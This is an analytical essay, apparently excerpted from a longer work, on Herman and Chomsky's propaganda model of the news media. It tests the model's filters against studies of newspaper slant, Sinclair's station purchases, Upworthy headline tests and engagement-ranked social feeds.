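Many critics say that the American news media exist to protect the powerful. Most journalists would deny this, most of them sincerely. The best-known account of how the critics could still be right is the propaganda model, which the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky set out in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988).

In this model, a story must pass through five filters before it reaches the public: ownership, advertising, sourcing, flak and anti-communist ideology. Flak means organised complaints and threats, such as lawsuits or a government's threat to revoke a broadcaster's licence. Herman (2000), in *The Propaganda Model*, calls the result a "guided market system", in which many people and companies act independently but respond to the same pressures.

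Suppose a reporter wants to investigate a car factory that dumps waste in a river. Her editor has little money for long investigations. The manufacturer advertises every week, and its lawyers are quick to sue. Its press office offers a free story about the new model. Nobody has to forbid the investigation for it to be dropped, and after a few such disappointments the reporter may stop suggesting investigations like it.

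In ZNetwork's *What makes mainstream media mainstream*, Chomsky adds that some of the filtering happens before anyone becomes a journalist. He argues that schools and universities reward conformity and get rid of troublemakers, so the people who remain sincerely hold the expected views. This is selection of personnel, as in the police force that promotes officers who make many arrests. Journalists would be sincere if Chomsky is right, but also if the model were false, so their sincerity is not evidence for or against it.

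### How each filter works

| Filter | How it could shape the news | Main process |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Rich owners give orders, or hire editors who share their views. | Intention, and selection of personnel |
| Advertising | Outlets that suit advertisers have more money. | Selection among outlets, and reinforcement when an editor drops whatever costs him advertisements |
| Sourcing | Governments and companies supply cheap material that editors trust. | Reinforcement of reporters' habits, and intention on the part of press officers |
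| Flak | Complaints and threats make some stories expensive. | Intention on the part of the complainers, and reinforcement of editors' caution |
| Anti-communism | Shared beliefs make some stories seem important and others absurd. | Belief, which selection of personnel may help to maintain |

Herman and Chomsky's best example of selection among outlets comes from a British history of the press by James Curran and Jean Seaton. Early in the nineteenth century, British governments tried and failed to suppress radical newspapers with taxes and prosecutions. Parliament repealed the taxes between 1853 and 1869. New local dailies then appeared, but none founded in the rest of the century was a working-class paper. Papers with plenty of advertising could sell for less than they cost to produce, and papers without it could not compete. The Daily Herald, which supported the Labour Party, still had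 4.7 million readers in its last year, 1964. It had 8.1% of the circulation of national dailies but only 3.5% of their advertising revenue.

The advertisers may not have cared about the Herald's politics. If they avoided it because its readers had little money, advertising selected *for* prosperous readers, and radical papers disappeared because their readers were poor. The result looks like political censorship, but on this explanation a radical paper with rich readers would still have attracted advertisers.

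A recent case of flak shows how hard it can be to separate intention from caution. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), threatened action over remarks that the comedian Jimmy Kimmel had made on ABC. Nexstar, which owned ABC stations and needed the FCC's approval for a merger, announced that it would stop showing the programme. ABC then suspended it, but brought it back within a week after a public outcry. Carr said openly what he wanted. Nexstar denied that the FCC had influenced its decision, and an outsider can't easily tell whether that was true. (The show was comedy rather than news, but the same companies broadcast both.)

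### Conspiracy theory or functionalism?

Critics soon called the propaganda model a conspiracy theory. Herman and Chomsky had written that coverage of the 1973 Paris peace agreement on Vietnam was "designed by the loyal media to serve the needs of state power". The communications scholar Robert Entman objected that they had described this as conscious. Herman answered, correctly, that "consciously" was Entman's own word, though "designed" does suggest intention.

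Herman's main reply, a better one, is that thousands of journalists can make the same mistake without coordinating, because they rely on the same official sources, share the same beliefs and fear the same reprisals. He accepts that governments and companies sometimes do act together, but thinks such cases are secondary.

He then goes too far by calling intent "an unmeasurable red herring". It is often hard to know what a reporter was thinking, and a reporter who has absorbed a bias will not mention it in an interview. But owners write memos and choose between options, as the town council did with its benches, and these can provide evidence of their intent. Whether an owner ordered a change in coverage also affects what would happen if someone else bought the paper.

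Other critics, mostly on the left, accused the model of functionalism. The sociologist Philip Schlesinger found it highly deterministic and complained that it did not weight its five filters. Herman replied that the model includes the mechanisms by which the powerful protect their interests and shows "a dynamic and self-protecting system in operation". Herman and Chomsky later told Mullen (2009), in *The Propaganda Model after 20 Years*, that a propaganda model by definition points to a propaganda function, and that most participants may be unaware of it. They considered the charge of functionalism serious only if the model failed to enlighten or predict.

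Herman is right that the model has mechanisms, but most of them lead from the filters to the coverage. Elster demanded a mechanism that leads back from the benefit to the arrangement that produces it, and "self-protecting" implies that one exists.

### Three claims in one

The propaganda model, at least as many readers understand it, combines three claims:

1. News coverage helps the powerful.
2. The filters produce this coverage.
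3. The filters persist because the coverage helps the powerful.

Most of Herman and Chomsky's own evidence concerns what the media print and broadcast. They compare the coverage of pairs of similar events. In the early 1980s, for example, the governments of Poland and Turkey both suppressed trade unions. According to Herman, the American media condemned the government of Poland, a Soviet ally, and showed little interest in Turkey, a US ally. In their best-known comparison, The New York Times published 78 articles about Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest murdered by the Polish secret police in 1984, and 57 articles in total about a hundred priests, nuns and other religious victims murdered in Latin America.

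A comparison like this needs cases that differ only in who did the killing. Popiełuszko's killers stood trial in open court, which gave reporters something new to write about each day, while few of the killers in Latin America faced a trial. That difference probably explains some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Even a perfect comparison would show only that coverage matched the American government's interests, not that it helped the government. Herman insists that the model describes how the media behave, not their effects. He points out that much of the public opposed the Vietnam War and the North American Free Trade Agreement despite the coverage. When critics cited this opposition against the model, he answered that by the same logic Pravda, the Soviet party's newspaper, would not have served a propaganda function, since many Soviet citizens disbelieved it.

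The comparison with Pravda does not help Herman much. Soviet leaders wanted Pravda to persuade people, so it had that purpose even when it failed. Herman and Chomsky deny that anybody plans American coverage in this way, so a benefit to the powerful can explain the coverage only if the benefit is real. Herman does suggest that coverage can benefit elites even if it persuades nobody, by creating enough confusion and apathy for them to go ahead with their plans. That could be true, but it is a claim about effects and needs its own evidence.

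The media scholar Daniel Hallin argued that Herman and Chomsky had neglected journalists' professional standards, but his own research gives the second claim some support. He found that American television's framing of the wars in Central America followed the debate among politicians in Washington almost entirely. The two accounts are quite close on this point, since Herman thinks professional standards help to produce this pattern because reporters learn from them to treat officials as the most credible sources.

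The model predicts that coverage will be uncritical when elites agree and more open when they disagree. But Herman says that elites were divided over Central America in the 1980s and that the media were still subservient, perhaps more so than the model predicted. He and Chomsky also told Mullen that coverage of the Iraq war suggested the model "can do very well even without a firm elite consensus". If coverage is just as uncritical when elites disagree, that should count against the prediction. Herman and Chomsky have also changed the fifth filter, replacing anti-communism with faith in free markets after the Soviet Union collapsed and later adding the "war on terror". They may have been right each time, but it is easy to find a dominant ideology after reading the coverage.

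### Readers against owners

If readers want slanted news, a newspaper may be slanted simply because slant sells. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared this explanation with the influence of owners in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010). They studied 433 American daily newspapers, which together had 74% of the country's daily circulation.

Gentzkow and Shapiro measured slant by comparing newspapers' language with that of politicians. They picked 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other in congressional speeches in 2005. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted the phrases in each paper's news articles and estimated how Republican a politician who talked the same way would be. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the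 more conservative Washington Times used it 1.3 times as often.

Within a state, the politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained about 22% of the variation in slant. Its owner's identity explained about 4%, which could easily have been chance, and owners' political donations did not predict slant. To check whether slant had shaped readers' politics instead, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted those politics from local church attendance, which newspapers are unlikely to affect, and still found the link with slant.

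The 22% figure probably understates the importance of readers. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied their measure to members of Congress, it captured only about 37% of the variation in what they wanted to measure, and the rest was noise. If the measure is equally noisy for newspapers, readers account for roughly 60% of the real variation and owners for about 10%.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that most owners push their own party's line, but weaker evidence against Herman and Chomsky's model, which is about what nearly all the large papers have in common. If every paper treats a trade agreement as obviously sensible, and both parties' leaders do too, a measure of the difference between Republican and Democratic language will not detect that shared view. Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their index compares newspapers with each other, not with unbiased reporting. They also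 did not test whether advertisers prefer certain content.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also had no direct evidence of how newspapers come to match their readers' politics. As in the invented country of 100 newspapers, unpopular newspapers may close or editors may change what they print. Gentzkow and Shapiro think the choice of editorial staff is a likely mechanism. Reporters sharing their neighbours' politics is probably not the full explanation, because stories by reporters in Washington also matched the politics of readers back home.

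### When a station changes hands

Most owners may care mainly about profit, but a few with strong views could still have a large effect. The political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain (2019) studied one such owner, the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a conservative company that owns local television stations across the United States. In September 2017 it bought 14 more stations. Martin and McCrain compared the ones among these 14 that broadcast their own news with other stations in the same markets, before and after the sale. Their data covered 743 stations and 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes each.

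After the sale, the share of time that the new Sinclair stations gave to national politics rose by about three percentage points compared with their rivals, or about a quarter of the average level. The share given to local politics fell by about one and a half points. The language of their political coverage also moved to the right by about as much as a typical station differs from the average. Viewer demand does not seem to explain these changes. The stations lost about 600 households each, a change small enough to be due to chance, and stations that Sinclair already owned had about 7,000 fewer viewing households than rivals in the same market.

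Cost explains part of the change, since Sinclair can make one segment about Washington and show it on all its stations. Sinclair also gave more time to the scandals around President Trump, which a purely partisan owner would presumably have avoided. But cost does not explain the move to the right, because a neutral segment would have been just as easy to share. Sinclair required its stations to show commentaries by Boris Epshteyn, a former Trump official, so at least some of the slant was intentional.

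Sinclair's savings have also affected policing. Nicola Mastrorocco and Arianna Ornaghi (2025) found that stations covered less local crime after Sinclair bought them, and that the police then solved a smaller share of crimes. Sinclair has no obvious way to gain from this, so the drop appears to be a by-product of cheaper news.

More recently, Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post, acted against his readers' wishes. In October 2024 he stopped the paper from endorsing a candidate for president, and more than 250,000 subscribers cancelled, according to NPR. In February 2025 he announced that the opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets", and NPR reported another 75,000 cancellations within days. Bezos can afford such losses, so they need not lead him to reverse course as they might a poorer owner. Gentzkow and Shapiro left opinion pages out of their study wherever they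 could, so it would not have covered most of this.

### What stays on the homepage

Editors can also favour stories that suit their own politics. In *Disentangling Demand and Supply of Media Bias*, Leung and Strumpf (2024) tried to detect this from how long articles stay on a newspaper's homepage. They followed more than 80,000 articles from The New York Times and more than 20,000 from The Wall Street Journal between 2021 and 2023. They estimated each article's popularity by counting the tweets that linked to it, and scored its politics with a program trained on tweets by about 2,100 politicians.

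Popular articles generally stayed longer. At The New York Times, articles that sounded more Democratic also stayed longer than equally popular ones that did not. Sounding more Democratic by a typical amount reduced an article's chance of removal in any hour by about 2%, for example from 5% to 4.9%. At The Wall Street Journal, political slant had no clear effect overall, although conservative articles stayed longer in some sections, such as US news.

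Leung and Strumpf attribute the remaining difference to the newspaper rather than its readers. This assumes that tweets are a good measure of what readers want. The New York Times gets most of its revenue from subscriptions, and an article that few people tweet may still please subscribers. One of their examples is an article about the deaths of 46 migrants in a lorry in Texas, which quoted the state's Republican governor blaming President Biden and left the homepage within about three hours despite more than 600 tweets. A simpler explanation is that editors often replace the first report of a disaster with a fuller one.

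### How slant spreads

Readers' preferences and owners' influence are not really separate, because news can change what readers want. In *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2022) estimated how watching the conservative cable channel Fox News affected the language of 718 local newspapers, using 15.1 million article extracts from 2005 to 2008. To do this, they used differences in Fox's channel number from place to place. People watch a channel more if its number is low, and Fox's number varied for reasons that had little to do with local politics.

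Local newspapers moved to the right in places where Fox's channel number led people to watch more of it. An increase of one standard deviation in viewing moved them by half a standard deviation. The papers were probably not just copying Fox, because their stories about local schools and hospitals moved to the right too, and Fox did not cover those. The change appeared several years after Fox arrived, at about the same time as Fox's effect on voting, and was larger in the counties where Fox had changed more votes. Widmer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Fox changed readers' politics and the newspapers followed their readers.

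Slanted news can therefore sustain itself, because it makes some readers want more of it and their demand keeps it profitable. This complicates Gentzkow and Shapiro's result, since earlier coverage may have created part of the demand they measured. But the loop does not particularly favour the powerful, since a left-wing network with a low channel number might have moved newspapers the other way.

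### Headlines that win

On some news sites, selection happens in public view and within hours. Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012, became very popular by testing its headlines. Editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story, and the site showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. The drafts supplied the variation, the clicks determined which headline was selected, and the site kept the winner.

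In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues used records of 22,743 of these tests, with about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks. They analysed the 12,448 tests that remained after filtering by rules they had set in advance. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. On average, 100,000 showings of a headline produced only about 1,390 clicks, so one more negative word would add about 32.

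According to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*, two teams independently submitted papers on these data in the same week, with almost identical results, and then collaborated. Their agreement makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but it doesn't broaden the evidence, because both teams studied the same site. Digital Content Next, in *Do negative headlines drive news traffic* (2023), points out that the tests date from 2013 to 2015 and asks whether readers would react the same way now. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, returned to Upworthy's archive and found that headlines that were negative and mentioned group identities raised the click rate by 9.9%.

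Upworthy randomly assigned whole headlines, not single words. In one test, a headline about a woman raped at work, whose boss tried to silence her, got clicks from 0.92% of the people who saw it. Another headline for the same story, with a request to give 12 minutes to support the troops, got clicks from only 0.21%. The first has more negative words, but it also makes clear what the story is about. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity and looked at thousands of tests, which reduces the problem of such differences but doesn't eliminate it.

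The tests are good evidence that negative headlines attracted clicks and therefore tended to win. Attracting clicks was then a selected function of the winners' negative wording, whether or not the editors knew which words had attracted the clicks. But each headline belongs to one story, so the style persists only if editors write more negative headlines after earlier ones win. A researcher could check this by comparing what each editor wrote after a negative headline won with what the same editor wrote after one lost.

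Choosing headlines by clicks also does not select for everything readers value. A misleading headline could win Upworthy's test by drawing more clicks, even if the people who clicked felt cheated and never came back.

### Ranking by engagement

Social media platforms apply a similar process to millions of posts at once. Many use engagement-based ranking, which predicts which posts a user will click on, like, share or reply to, and puts those near the top. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's system selected for users in 2023 with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed. The selected posts expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the system selected, and said that those posts made them feel worse about the other side.

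This could happen without anyone at Twitter wanting angry posts. Engineers designed the system to increase engagement, and anger increased it. In this respect, the anger is like the middle armrests that the parks department never planned.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) tested the political effects of the ranked feed on the same platform, by then called X. In 2023 they randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed used the platform more and became more conservative on several questions, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. The feed showed them more posts by conservative activists and fewer by traditional news organisations. Switching the ranking off did not have the opposite effect, apparently because users kept following the activists they had discovered.

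The increase in use gives X a good commercial reason to keep the ranking. The change in opinion might give its owner, Elon Musk, another reason, since he campaigned for Trump in 2024. The experiment can't separate these motives. A case where they conflicted would be more informative, for example if X kept a ranking change that moved users to the right but made them spend less time on the site.

### Do the filters last because they protect the powerful?

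The evidence supports several modest functional claims about the news. Newspapers' slant persists partly because it suits their readers, and negative headlines get chosen because people click on them. National segments on local television persist at least partly because they are cheap. In each case, somebody benefits from the effect and can continue the practice. Herman and Chomsky's larger claim that the news serves the powerful needs a similar link between those who benefit and those who can continue the practice.

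Each filter also has a simpler explanation. Companies advertise to sell their products, reporters quote officials because officials are easy to reach, and chains buy stations to save money. If these reasons are enough to explain the filters, any protection that the powerful get from the news is a by-product of how the news business works, however valuable it is to them.

Flak is the clearest exception. Herman notes that large companies help fund Accuracy in Media, a group that attacks reporting it considers too left-wing. If the companies fund it because the attacks produce friendlier coverage, this filter does persist because of its effect, and the explanation is mostly intentional.

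Media ownership may also be part of a feedback loop. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman's study of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which allowed companies to own more broadcasting stations. Newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from the law covered it more favourably. If that coverage helped the law to pass, it also helped to create bigger owners, who could arrange more favourable coverage. But the law passed the Senate 91 to 5 and the House 414 to 16, so it would very probably have passed with hostile coverage too.

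The internet provided a rough interruption test of the advertising filter. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2006 to less than $10 billion in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's estimates, as advertisers moved to search engines and social media. If companies had advertised in newspapers partly to keep the news friendly, some should have kept advertising after the advertisements stopped selling much. Most of them left, which suggests that the filter had lasted because advertisements sold goods.

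A defender of the model could answer that rich people rescued newspapers in another way, by buying them. Bezos bought The Washington Post for $250 million in 2013, when it was losing readers and advertising. If wealthy people buy influential papers whenever they are in trouble, and do so for the influence, then elite control of the press is resilient in Pettit's sense. But more than a third of American newspapers have closed since 2005, most without a billionaire stepping in. It would be worth finding out whether rich buyers chose the papers that politicians read, or just the ones that looked most likely to make money again.
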